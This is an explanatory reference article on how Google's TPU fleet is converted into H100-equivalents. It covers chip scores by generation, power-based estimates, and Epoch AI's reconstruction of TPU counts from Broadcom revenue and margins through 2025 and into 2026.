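# How Google's TPU Fleet Is Converted into H100-Equivalents

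## What an H100-equivalent is and how a TPU is scored in it

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for artificial intelligence. It mainly multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the arithmetic in training an AI model and in running the trained model (inference). Google has developed TPUs since 2015. It uses them to train and run its Gemini models and to support products such as Search and Maps, and it rents them to cloud customers, including the AI company Anthropic. Nvidia makes the best-known competing chips, and its H100 was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

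Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and credits TPUs for the lead. Google does not publish how many TPUs it has, so forecasters estimate the number from indirect evidence. They then convert it into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total rated computing power, because TPU generations differ widely in speed. The seventh generation, Ironwood, performs about 17 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the fourth.

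### Who makes a TPU, and who knows the count

Google decides the TPU's architecture. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns it into a physical design that a factory can manufacture and handles supply, including placing orders with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Google then buys the chips from Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data describes this division of labour, which changed little until the eighth generation, when the Taiwanese designer MediaTek became a second design partner. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, this ended an exclusive role Broadcom had held since 2015. TSMC still manufactures the chips.

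At least three companies have a good idea of how many TPUs exist, but none of them publishes the figure. Nvidia has to report its revenue from selling chips to other firms, whereas for most of the TPU's history Google sold only time on its chips. Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, but that figure combines Google's orders with those of other customers and with networking equipment, and it is a sum of money rather than a number of chips. The trade press doesn't know either. *With "Ironwood" TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025), The Next Platform's article on the Ironwood announcement, says the publication would "love to know how much TPU capacity Google has installed".

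Two recent changes make the reconstruction harder. With MediaTek involved, Broadcom's accounts may no longer cover every TPU. Google has also begun to let customers put TPUs in their own data centres, as Amin Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, announced in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). He counts nearly 100 TPU customers of all kinds. The number of TPUs that TSMC makes used to be close to the number that Google runs, but the two are now diverging.

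### The formula

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses the definition that this reference follows throughout. For one type of chip:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit rate ÷ 1,979 TFLOP/s)

Converting a fleet means doing this calculation for each TPU generation and adding the results. A TFLOP/s is a trillion arithmetic operations per second, and Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s.

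Each word in "peak dense 8-bit rate" affects the H100-equivalent figure. The peak rate is what the chip would reach if all its multipliers worked on every clock cycle. Real programs run slower, by amounts that differ between chips, and the later section on measured performance covers this gap.

"Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication in the matrix. Nvidia's chips also have a "sparse" mode for matrices in which half the numbers, in a fixed pattern, are zero. The hardware skips the zeros, which doubles the H100's rating to 3,958 TFLOP/s. TPUs have no equivalent mode. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* attributes this to their basic design, in which numbers move through the multipliers in lockstep, and skipping some would disrupt the timing that makes the chip efficient. Dividing by the H100's sparse rating by mistake would therefore halve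 every TPU's score.

"8-bit" means the chip stores each number in eight binary digits. The two common 8-bit formats are INT8, which stores whole numbers, and FP8, which stores floating-point numbers. FP8 covers a much wider range, with less precision at any given size. Epoch accepts either format.

Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* specification lists 4,614 TFLOP/s in FP8 for each chip. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 gives 2.33 H100e per chip, so a million Ironwood chips would be 2.33 million H100e. A full Ironwood pod, which is 9,216 chips that Google wires together as a single machine, comes to about 21,500 H100e.

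The word "chip" can mean a whole package or one of the pieces of silicon inside it. An Ironwood package holds two pieces, and Google's software presents each to the programmer as its own device. The rating of 4,614 covers both pieces together, so counting devices and multiplying by 2.33 would give a fleet twice its true size. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once gave a total of six million for the company's Blackwell chips, which also have two pieces of silicon per package, and Epoch AI reads this as three million chips in the usual sense. Google's TPU 8i Max will need the same care, since Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* describes it as two chips on one package.

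### Scores by generation

The table applies the formula to the generations that matter for present estimates. Rates are in trillions of operations per second, dense.

| Chip | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 275 (INT8) | 0.14 |
| TPU v5e | 197 | 394 (INT8) | 0.20 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 918 (INT8) | 0.46 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 1,836 (INT8) | 0.93 |
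| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 (FP8) | 2.33 |
| TPU 8t | missing | about 6,300, inferred from a 4-bit rating of 12,600 | about 3.2 |
| TPU 8i | missing | about 5,050, inferred from a 4-bit rating of 10,100; sources conflict | about 2.6, possibly 5.1 |

The letters after the older TPU version numbers mark two product lines. Google built the "e" chips for efficiency and mostly for inference, and the "p" chips for training.

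The v5p and v6e rows use INT8 rates, which are double the FP8 rates of 459 and 918 trillion operations per second in Google's Ironwood specification. Both sets of figures are right. Ironwood is the first TPU with FP8 arithmetic in hardware, as The Next Platform noted, and on the older chips customers ran inference in INT8 and training in BF16, a 16-bit format. The older chips therefore run no faster in FP8 than in BF16, but they run twice as fast in INT8. The v6e rate of 1,836 comes from Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* specification. The v5p rate of 918 comes from StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU*, as do the v5e figures. The Next Platform's numbers for a whole v5p pod agree with it, since 8.22 million trillion INT8 operations per second across 8,960 chips is 917 trillion per chip.

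Epoch uses a chip's highest 8-bit rating, so a v6e scores 0.93 rather than 0.46, a difference of 464,000 H100e for a million chips. The higher score is fair for INT8 inference. It is also fair for training if both chips use 16-bit numbers, since the ratio is again 0.93. But if the H100 trains in FP8 while the v6e stays in BF16, the v6e is worth only 0.46 of an H100. A single score per chip cannot capture this difference, which is a reason to treat the scores of pre-Ironwood generations as somewhat generous for training.

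The eighth generation raises a different problem because Google has mostly described it in 4-bit arithmetic. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) give the training chip, 8t, a peak of 12.6 PFLOP/s (12,600 TFLOP/s) in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, and write that native FP4 doubles the matrix unit's throughput. Halving the peak gives about 6,300 TFLOP/s in 8-bit, or 3.2 H100e, but this is an inference, not a specification. Google's presentation at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 did not settle the 8-bit figure. ServeTheHome's account, *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), gives only the FP4 total for a pod, 121 exaflops (121 million TFLOP/s).

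In the launch announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat promised nearly three times the compute per pod of the previous generation, which could mislead a forecaster. The 121 exaflops total is 2.8 times Ironwood's 42.5, but the 121 is in 4-bit and the 42.5 is in 8-bit. With both in 8-bit, the gain is about 1.4 times per pod and a little less per chip.

Sources disagree about whether the inference chip, 8i, reaches 10.1 PFLOP/s in FP4 or FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi, who are Google engineers, label the figure as FP4. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that a pod of 1,152 chips reaches 11.6 exaflops in FP8, which is also 10.1 PFLOP/s per chip. An 8i is worth 5.1 H100e if the figure is FP8 and about 2.6 if it is FP4.

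The lower score looks more likely. The higher one would make the inference chip more than 50 percent faster than the training chip in 8-bit arithmetic, although Google designed the training chip for maximum throughput. The heise article also describes the 8t as about 25 percent faster than the 8i, a comparison that only makes sense if both ratings are in the same format. Still, the 8i's score changes by a factor of two depending on the format of its rating, and the same uncertainty applies to the 8i Max, which has double the compute of the 8i according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* product page. In November 2026 Google still listed all its eighth-generation systems on that page as "coming soon", so the uncertainty affects forecasts much more than estimates of the fleet through 2025.

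### Why the number format matters

Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less memory traffic to move. Most chip designers use this to get twice as many operations out of the same hardware each time the length of the numbers halves. The H100 goes from 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit to 1,979 in 8-bit. Every TPU in the table from v5e to Ironwood also doubles, so its score is the same in either format.

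TPU v4 is the exception because, unlike the H100, it runs no faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. It performs 275 trillion operations per second in both BF16 and INT8, which is 28% of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic (275 ÷ 989) and 14% in 8-bit (275 ÷ 1,979). A million v4 chips are therefore 278,000 H100e by the 16-bit convention and 139,000 by the 8-bit one.

This has made published estimates hard to compare. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), an earlier Epoch estimate of what each company owned, converted at 16-bit performance, while Epoch's current databases convert at 8-bit. Anyone who compares the two to measure Google's growth has to correct for the v4s first. The correction shrinks over time because, by Epoch's estimate, v4 production ended in 2023 and later chips have far outweighed it.

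Epoch uses 8-bit performance because, as its researchers understand it, the major labs now use 8-bit formats widely for both inference and training. This is a judgement, since the labs disclose little about their practice, but the trend towards shorter formats is well established. Epoch also considered other measures, such as total processing performance, which multiplies the operation rate by the length of the numbers in bits. By that measure, a v4 working in 16-bit scores 275 × 16 = 4,400 and an H100 working in 8-bit scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which puts the v4 back at 28% of an H100. Epoch argues that the choice of measure makes no difference in most cases, and the table supports this for every chip from v5e to Ironwood.

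The more labs move to 4-bit numbers, the more an 8-bit unit will understate the performance of new chips relative to old ones. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so in work that can use 4-bit numbers, an 8t would run at 12,600 against the H100's 1,979, a ratio of 6.4 instead of the 8-bit ratio of 3.2. Google's engineers say FP4 preserves accuracy in large models, though they acknowledged at Hot Chips that not every operation can use it. A similar gap already exists in inference, partly for reasons other than number formats. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

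### Chip power, IT power, facility power

Some of the best evidence about Google's fleet comes in megawatts, and a megawatt figure is useless until one knows what it covers.

The smallest quantity is the power of the chips alone. Engineers describe it by thermal design power (TDP), roughly the highest electric power a chip can draw continuously. Nvidia lists TDP on its chips' data sheets. For recent TPUs, it has to come from outside estimates because, as XPU.pub points out, Google does not state Ironwood's power requirement.

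IT power is the peak power of all the computing equipment in the data centre, including the AI chips, the ordinary processors that feed them data (Ironwood has one such host for every four chips), the memory and the network. Facility power is what the whole site draws, so it also includes cooling and the losses in transformers and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, and would be 1 if no power went to cooling or losses.

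A hypothetical site has 10,000 chips, each with a TDP of 1,000 watts, so the chips account for 10 megawatts. Hosts, memory and network need another 6 megawatts, which brings IT power to 16 megawatts. Cooling and losses take 4 more, so the site draws 20 megawatts and has a PUE of 20 ÷ 16 = 1.25.

A forecaster has to do this calculation in reverse, from megawatts to chips. If a site is reported to have "20 megawatts" and the forecaster mistakes this for IT power, dividing by 1.6 kilowatts per chip gives 12,500 chips, which is 25% too many. Mistaking it for chip power alone gives 20,000, twice the true number. Companies announcing data centres often don't say whether they mean facility, IT or chip power.

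The invented site matches Epoch's rule of thumb that a data centre draws roughly twice the total TDP of its chips. But Epoch multiplied TDP by 2.5 when it estimated that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. A factor of 2 would give 24 gigawatts. A spread of that size is normal in this kind of work, and any chip count derived from power will vary by the same proportion.

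### Two routes to a fleet total

One method is to estimate how many TPUs of each generation Google has received, multiply each number by that generation's score in the table, and add the results. Epoch uses this method. To estimate the number of chips, it divides its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom for TPUs by an estimated price per chip, then splits the result by generation.

The split between TPU generations matters as much as the number of chips. Suppose Google received a hypothetical 1.2 million chips. If 1 million were v6e and 200,000 were Ironwood, the total would be about 1.4 million H100e. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 2.5 million. Even an accurate leaked chip count would therefore leave the H100e total quite uncertain without the production mix, which is each generation's share of the chips made.

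The other route starts from power. The forecaster multiplies the megawatts of IT power a company has for AI by fleet efficiency, which is the number of H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, averaged over all the chips in the fleet. If the 10,000 chips at the invented site each scored 1, its efficiency would be 10,000 ÷ 16 = 625 H100e per megawatt. A separate section covers the real figure for TPUs. If only facility power is known, the forecaster first divides it by the PUE.

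Epoch AI has used this method mainly for companies that run Nvidia chips and disclose their power. For OpenAI, Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assigns each year's new megawatts to the Nvidia models on sale that year, using the whole server's power per chip and an uncertain allowance for other IT equipment. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed capacity to about 1.7 million H100e. The method is harder to apply to Google because its chips' rated power is itself an estimate and its data centres also do a lot of work that doesn't involve AI chips.

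Counting chips from revenue and calculating from megawatts are both worth doing because they have different sources of error. The revenue method depends on prices and on Google's share of Broadcom's sales, while the power method depends on overheads. They are not fully independent checks, because each needs an assumption about the production mix, which Google has not published either.

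## Chip counts reconstructed from Broadcom's revenue

Google has been Broadcom's largest customer for AI chips, so Epoch AI starts its count of TPUs from Broadcom's revenue. Almost every input is uncertain, so Epoch runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the 90% interval.

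### Google's share of Broadcom's revenue

Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips in fiscal 2024. This revenue came from networking chips, which connect AI chips to one another, and custom AI accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs. Its executives have said on earnings calls that XPUs bring in roughly 65 to 70% of AI revenue, which works out to $8 to 8.5 billion for the year. Meta, the other main XPU customer, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Subtracting that leaves about $7 to 7.5 billion for Google's TPUs.

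Spending by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may need to be subtracted as well as Meta's. Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth Into 2026 and Beyond* counts three XPU customers in 2025 and says they are probably Google, Meta and ByteDance. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, also spoke of "our three customers" that year, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call*. If ByteDance was already buying in 2024, every $500 million it spent would lower the TPU figure by about 7%. On the other hand, the TPU figure could be too low, because Meta may have spent some of its $987 million on networking equipment, which should not be subtracted from XPU revenue.

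For fiscal 2025 the starting point is almost exactly $20 billion of AI revenue. Broadcom gave an XPU share of 65% for the third quarter, and Epoch applies it to the whole year, which gives $13 billion. It then estimates Google's part in several ways:

- Google's capital spending rose by about 75%, from $52 billion in 2024 to between $91 and 93 billion in 2025, mostly because of AI. If its spending on TPUs rose in proportion, it reached $12 to 13 billion.
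- Analysts have put Google at about 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue in 2025, which would be roughly $12 billion. The bank HSBC forecast 78% for 2026, when Broadcom would have more customers, so a share above 85% in 2025 is plausible.
- Other analysts' models put Google's XPU spending at $11 to 13 billion.

The agreement offers limited reassurance because the capital spending method starts from the 2024 estimate, including any error in it, and the analysts work from the same Broadcom disclosures. The $13 billion figure for all XPUs may also be too high. A poster in a SemiWiki forum thread, *Broadcom announced results for for 1Q26*, read an S&P Global chart as showing $11 to 12 billion, which would put Google's 90% share at $10 to 11 billion. This is weak evidence, but the gap is a fair indication of how far off the $12 billion estimate could be.

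### The price of a TPU

Google's contract with Broadcom is private, so Epoch estimates what each chip costs to make and then adds Broadcom's profit. The manufacturing cost has four parts. The first is the logic die, which does the arithmetic and whose cost depends on the wafer price, the die size and the proportion of dies that work. The second is high-bandwidth memory, which costs more as its capacity grows. The third is TSMC's charge for advanced packaging, which places the memory next to the die and connects them. The fourth covers power delivery hardware, the circuit board, and assembling and testing the module.

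The price then follows from Broadcom's gross margin, the fraction of the price left after manufacturing costs:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch uses a range of 50 to 65% for TPUs sold after fiscal 2023, so its estimates of the price Google pays run from 2 to 2.86 times the manufacturing cost, and the high end is 43% above the low end. The estimates of manufacturing cost for v6e and Ironwood, the chips that now matter most, vary by only about 20% from low to high, so the uncertainty about their price comes mainly from Broadcom's margin.

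The evidence on margins comes largely from Tan's remarks to investors. In early 2024 he said custom chips "can command margins similar to our corporate gross margin", which was then around 75%. During 2025 Broadcom consistently said that XPU margins were below the company's average, and hinted that they were also below its chip business's average, which was in the mid to high 60s. The bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 an analyst suggested 45 to 50%, which Tan firmly rejected, saying AI chip margins would be fairly consistent with those of the rest of the chip business. Epoch interprets this as 60 to 65%. Tan has a reason to make margins sound healthy to shareholders, so a range that extends down to 50% seems sensible.

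The table gives the resulting prices. The column of price per H100e divides each median price by the chip's score.

| Generation | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google | Median price | Price per H100e | Outside estimates of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 | $33,000 | |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 | $24,500 | |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | $13,600 | $3,000 |
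| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | $12,900 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | $4,400 | $4,000 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | $5,100 | $8,000, $12,000, $13,000 |

The v4i is an inference-only relative of the v4. The median prices for recent chips correspond to a margin of about 57.5%, the middle of the range. For example, dividing Ironwood's average manufacturing cost of $5,050 by 0.425 gives about $11,900. The prices cover only the chip module, not networking, to match the revenue figures, because Broadcom counts networking separately from XPUs.

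A semiconductor research firm cited by Epoch gives price estimates close to the model's for v5e, v5p and v6e, but its estimate for Ironwood is $8,000. The Information reported $12,000 for Ironwood, and another analyst estimated $13,000. The $8,000 figure is also hard to reconcile with Broadcom's margins. If Ironwood costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, Broadcom's margin at that price would be 31 to 43%, below even the range that Tan rejected. Either the price is wrong or the chip is much cheaper to make than modeled.

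The disagreement hardly affects estimates of the fleet through 2025, because Google had received few Ironwoods by then, but it matters a great deal for 2026. A billion dollars buys 125,000 Ironwoods (291,000 H100e) at $8,000 each, but only 77,000 (179,000 H100e) at $13,000.

### Which generations the money bought

The price per H100e fell by about two thirds between the v5 chips and v6e, so the compute total depends heavily on when Google switched from one to the other. The extreme case would be that Google spent the whole $12 billion of fiscal 2025 on a single generation, at the median price.

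| All $12 billion spent on | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| v5p | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| v6e | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

Assigning the same revenue to v6e instead of v5p raises the number of chips by 46% and almost triples the compute. Assigning it to Ironwood instead of v6e cuts the number of chips by two thirds but lowers the compute by only 14%. Misjudging when v6e replaced the v5 chips therefore causes a large error in the H100e total, while misjudging when Ironwood replaced v6e mainly affects the chip count.

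In practice, Google buys a mix of chips in a quarter, so the model divides spending by a weighted average price. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Google bought about 729,000 v6e and 51,000 Ironwood chips in the third calendar quarter of 2025, or 93.4% and 6.6% of the total. The average price is then 0.934 × $4,059 + 0.066 × $11,737, or about $4,560. Dividing spending of $3.56 billion by that price gives about 781,000 chips, which convert to 796,000 H100e, with Ironwood supplying 15% of the compute.

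Epoch takes its percentages for the production mix from conversations with experts and trade reporting, and draws some general rules from the same sources. TPU production tends to follow a "one chip at a time" pattern, in which the factory switches from one generation to the next within a few months, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Google runs two of these lines in parallel, one for smaller, mostly inference chips and one for training chips, where Ironwood follows v5p. Production of a chip starts around the time Google announces its preview for cloud customers, or earlier. For example, Google was making v5e in meaningful numbers several months before its preview in August 2023.

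#### The January 2026 revision

Epoch AI corrected some of these rules in January 2026, after expert feedback, to model faster switches between generations (*Changelog*, 2026). The revised model has more v5p in 2024, phases out v5e by the end of that year, makes v6e the dominant chip by the first quarter of 2025 and starts the move to Ironwood in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch also lowered the margins it assumes, from 65–75% to 55–70% for fiscal 2023 and from 50–70% to 50–65% afterwards.

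The revision raised the number of TPUs by 5.28%, their total cost by 2.73%, and their total computing power by 36%. The average TPU in the model therefore became 29% more powerful (1.36 ÷ 1.0528 ≈ 1.29), entirely because of the change in production mix.

The chip count probably moved so little because two effects partly cancelled out. Lower margins make each chip cheaper, so the same money buys more of them. Lowering the midpoint of the later range from 60% to 57.5% would by itself add about 6% to the count. But v6e costs more than v5e, so a faster switch to v6e means fewer chips. Both changes increased the compute total.

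The assumed mix of TPU versions may still need correction. Epoch's written method assumes that v5p production stayed roughly constant through fiscal 2025, but in the January estimates it falls from 134,000 chips in the last quarter of 2024 to 32,000 in the second quarter of 2025, and then stops. If v5p production had continued at the 2024 rate until November 2025, Google would have spent about $1.9 billion on v5p that the model assigns to v6e. That would lower the fleet estimate by nearly 300,000 H100e, or 10%.

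### The fleet at the end of 2025

The January estimates run from late 2022, when the model's first Broadcom quarter begins, to 2 November 2025, when Broadcom's fiscal year ended. Adding up Epoch's median for every quarter gives these totals:

| Generation | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| v4i and v4 | 293,000 | 39,000 |
| v5e | 2,358,000 | 468,000 |
| v5p | 665,000 | 308,000 |
| v6e | 2,264,000 | 2,100,000 |
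| v7 (Ironwood) | 80,000 | 187,000 |
| Total | 5,660,000 | 3,103,000 |

The fleet has slightly more v5e chips than v6e chips, but the v6e chips provide two thirds of its compute and the v5e chips only 15%. The fleet estimate therefore depends mostly on how many v6e chips Google bought in about a year.

The table stops two months before the end of 2025. In the model, Google receives about 9,300 H100e a day from 1 October to 2 November. At that rate, it would add about 550,000 more by 31 December, bringing the fleet to 3.65 million H100e. Ironwood production was still growing, so about 3.7 million is a reasonable figure for the end of the year. Extending the chip count in the same way gives about 6.2 million chips.

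A press figure of "3.8 million TPUs" looks like a mistake over units, because it is within a few percent of the fleet measured in H100e and nearly 40% below the number of physical chips. In the model, the number of physical chips passed 3.8 million in March 2025. Treating the figure as a chip count and multiplying it by a score, even the 0.93 of a v6e, would convert the fleet a second time.

#### How wide the interval is

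Epoch gives a 90% interval for each generation in each quarter. For v6e in the third quarter of 2025, the interval is 563,000 to 921,000 chips, or 522,000 to 855,000 H100e. The Ironwood interval for the same quarter is proportionally wider, at 24,000 to 78,000 chips, because nobody outside the companies knows how quickly production started.

The uncertainty in the whole fleet's total depends on how the errors in the separate rows are related. If the errors were all independent, they would mostly cancel, and the total of 3.1 million H100e would be accurate to about 9%. If they all went in the same direction, the total could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.1 million. The true uncertainty is probably closer to this wider range, because the same assumptions about margins and Google's share of revenue affect every quarter. Scaling the wider range to the year-end estimate of 3.7 million H100e gives about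 2.6 to 4.9 million. This is slightly narrower than the typical interval for a single entry in the database, which according to Epoch extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

These ranges cover only the uncertainties included in the model. The January revision changed the total by 36%, about the same as the gap between the estimate and the top of the wide range. Anyone who had treated the earlier interval as the limit of reasonable change would have been surprised.

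Leaving out older chips matters much less. The model has no TPUs from before late 2022, and it doesn't subtract chips that Google has retired. All the v4 and v4i chips in the table provide 1% of the compute, so adding even several times as many older chips would change the total little.

Outside counts for 2025 are similar. Mizuho, a Japanese bank, estimated that about 2.4 million TPUs shipped that year, according to 龙玥's *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The model reaches 2.35 million by 2 November and about 2.9 million if extended to the end of December. Mizuho's total is about 16% lower than the extended figure, well within the model's intervals, but it isn't broken down by TPU generation, so it can't be used to check the compute estimate.

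### Testing the method on the summer of 2026

Broadcom reported $16.7 billion in AI revenue for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, up 221% from a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. That approached its AI revenue for all of fiscal 2025. The quarter ended on 2 August (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan told analysts that XPUs made up 73% of the AI revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. That puts XPU revenue at $12.2 billion.

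In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Somala and You (2026) estimate for Epoch that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. They put those shipments at 2 million H100e, about double the previous quarter's total. "Third quarter" most likely means the fiscal quarter that ended in August, because they published on 4 November, before Broadcom had reported on any later period. The database's typical interval is a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which would give a range of about 1.3 to 3 million H100e.

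At $12,000 each, 800,000 chips would cost Google and Anthropic $9.6 billion, or 79% of Broadcom's XPU revenue, close to the 78% HSBC had forecast for the year. The published figures are therefore consistent with each other, but this only weakly confirms the chip count, since Somala and You presumably started from the same revenue. The count depends heavily on TPUs' share of XPU revenue. If that share were 70% instead of 79%, there would be 711,000 chips, or 1.7 million H100e. At 90%, the share assumed for 2025, there would be 914,000 chips, or 2.1 million H100e.

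Two million H100e from 800,000 chips is an average of 2.5 per chip, a little above Ironwood's 2.33. Both totals are rounded, so the shipments could have been almost entirely Ironwood, but they could also have included some of the new TPU 8i, which Broadcom had begun to ship. In the previous quarter, about 485,000 chips supplied 1 million H100e, or 2.1 per chip. That average would fit a mix of four fifths Ironwood and one fifth v6e, and a move to nearly all Ironwood would explain why compute grew faster than the number of chips.

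Chip counts and compute diverge more over a full year. In the model, Google received 781,000 chips in the third calendar quarter of 2025 and Broadcom shipped only slightly more a year later, but the compute rose from 0.8 million to 2 million H100e. If the model is roughly right, Tan's statement that XPU shipments grew more than 3.5 times in a year must refer to their value. Broadcom's revenue supports this reading. TrendForce reports AI revenue of $5.2 billion for the same quarter of 2025, and 65% of that is $3.4 billion, so $12.2 billion a year later is 3.6 times as much.

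The XPU share of AI revenue is less stable than the model for 2024 and 2025 assumes. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Driven by XPU Momentum* describes networking as a growing part of AI revenue in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 and expected to grow further in the second. By the third quarter, the XPU share was back up to 73%. Applying the old range of 65 to 70% to that quarter would have given XPU revenue of $10.9 to 11.7 billion and undercounted Ironwoods by 40,000 to 110,000.

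A temporary dip in the XPU share would also explain a mismatch in the growth rates. Broadcom's AI revenue rose by about 55% in the third quarter, from $10.8 billion in the second. TPU spending must have grown much faster than that if the number of chips rose by 65% and the average chip became more expensive. If the XPU share had fallen to, say, 60% in the second quarter, XPU revenue would have risen by 88% in the third, which is consistent with that faster growth.

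### What Broadcom's revenue no longer shows

#### Other customers and Anthropic's racks

Google's share was fairly easy to estimate when Broadcom had one very large XPU customer and one or two small ones. Broadcom had six by the summer of 2026, according to the call transcript in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Tan said in the spring that the chip for one of them, OpenAI, was on track for production in late 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, but Broadcom was already shipping the chip, called Jalapeno, in the quarter that ended in August. Tan expected production shipments of an accelerator for Meta to follow in the fourth quarter. Two other customers had placed orders worth $6 billion, with deliveries starting in late 2026.

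Broadcom does not publish what each customer pays, so the share of its AI revenue that comes from TPUs has to be estimated, and the same percentage error means more chips as revenue grows. Constellation Research's *Broadcom AI revenue surges in fiscal first quarter* (2026) reports that Broadcom earned $8.4 billion from AI chips in the first fiscal quarter of 2026. Adding the next two quarters and Broadcom's forecast of $21.7 billion for the fourth brings the year's total to about $58 billion. At that level, an error of one percentage point in the TPU share changes the estimate by 48,000 Ironwoods, or more than 110,000 H100e.

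Few other single facts could change the estimate as much as the identity of a large Broadcom customer. In September 2025 Broadcom announced orders of over $10 billion from a customer it didn't name, and Counterpoint Research reported that the customer was understood to be OpenAI. In December Tan revealed that the customer was Anthropic, which was buying Google's TPUs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A forecaster who had followed the earlier reports and subtracted $10 billion of OpenAI orders from future XPU revenue would have undercounted TPUs by about 830,000 Ironwoods, or 1.9 million H100e.

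Anthropic's order also complicates the estimate because Tan described it as an order for "AI racks". A rack is a finished cabinet that includes host processors, cooling and power supplies, whereas the prices in the model cover only the chip module. Dividing rack revenue by a module price therefore gives too many chips. Nvidia's prices give a rough idea of the error, since Epoch cites an estimate that a complete eight-chip H100 server, with some networking included, sells for 38% more than the chips in it. If $4 billion of the third quarter's TPU revenue was for racks at a similar premium, it would have paid for 242,000 Ironwoods, rather than the 333,000 calculated from the module price. The difference is 214,000 H100e, about a tenth of the quarter's estimate.

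Broadcom delivered Ironwood "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google" during the quarter, in Tan's words, and planned to speed up deliveries to Anthropic in the next. Because Anthropic owns the chips it receives, even a perfect count of Broadcom's TPU shipments would overstate what Google added to its own fleet. Epoch says it will average its TPU prices over all customers once outside sales begin in 2026. That should improve the cost estimates, but a forecaster still has to divide the chips between Google and Anthropic, and Broadcom has not disclosed the split.

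#### MediaTek's chips

Leaving out MediaTek's TPUs makes the total too low. Tan said Broadcom was shipping the 8i, the new inference chip, ahead of MediaTek's 8t, the new training chip. GO Markets, a brokerage, says instead that Broadcom designs the training chip and MediaTek the inference chip. Tan's account is better evidence because he was describing what his own company was delivering.

If the 8t was not yet shipping in the summer of 2026, the estimate of 2 million H100e for that quarter leaves out little computing power. The undercount will grow as MediaTek's production does. Every 100,000 8t chips would add about 320,000 H100e not reflected in Broadcom's revenue, assuming the 8-bit score inferred from the chip's 4-bit rating is right. To count them the same way, a forecaster would need MediaTek's revenue from Google and a separate estimate of its margin, which may be lower than Broadcom's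 because companies often bring in a second supplier to pay less.

#### Fiscal quarters

Broadcom's fiscal quarters end about two months before calendar quarters, so Epoch redistributes its results across calendar quarters by assuming that Broadcom sells chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. This creates small discrepancies. For example, the revised model phases out v5e by the end of 2024, but the calendar table still has 96,000 v5e chips in early 2025. This is probably because Broadcom's first fiscal quarter of 2025 ran from November to early February, and the assumption spreads that quarter's v5e chips evenly across it.

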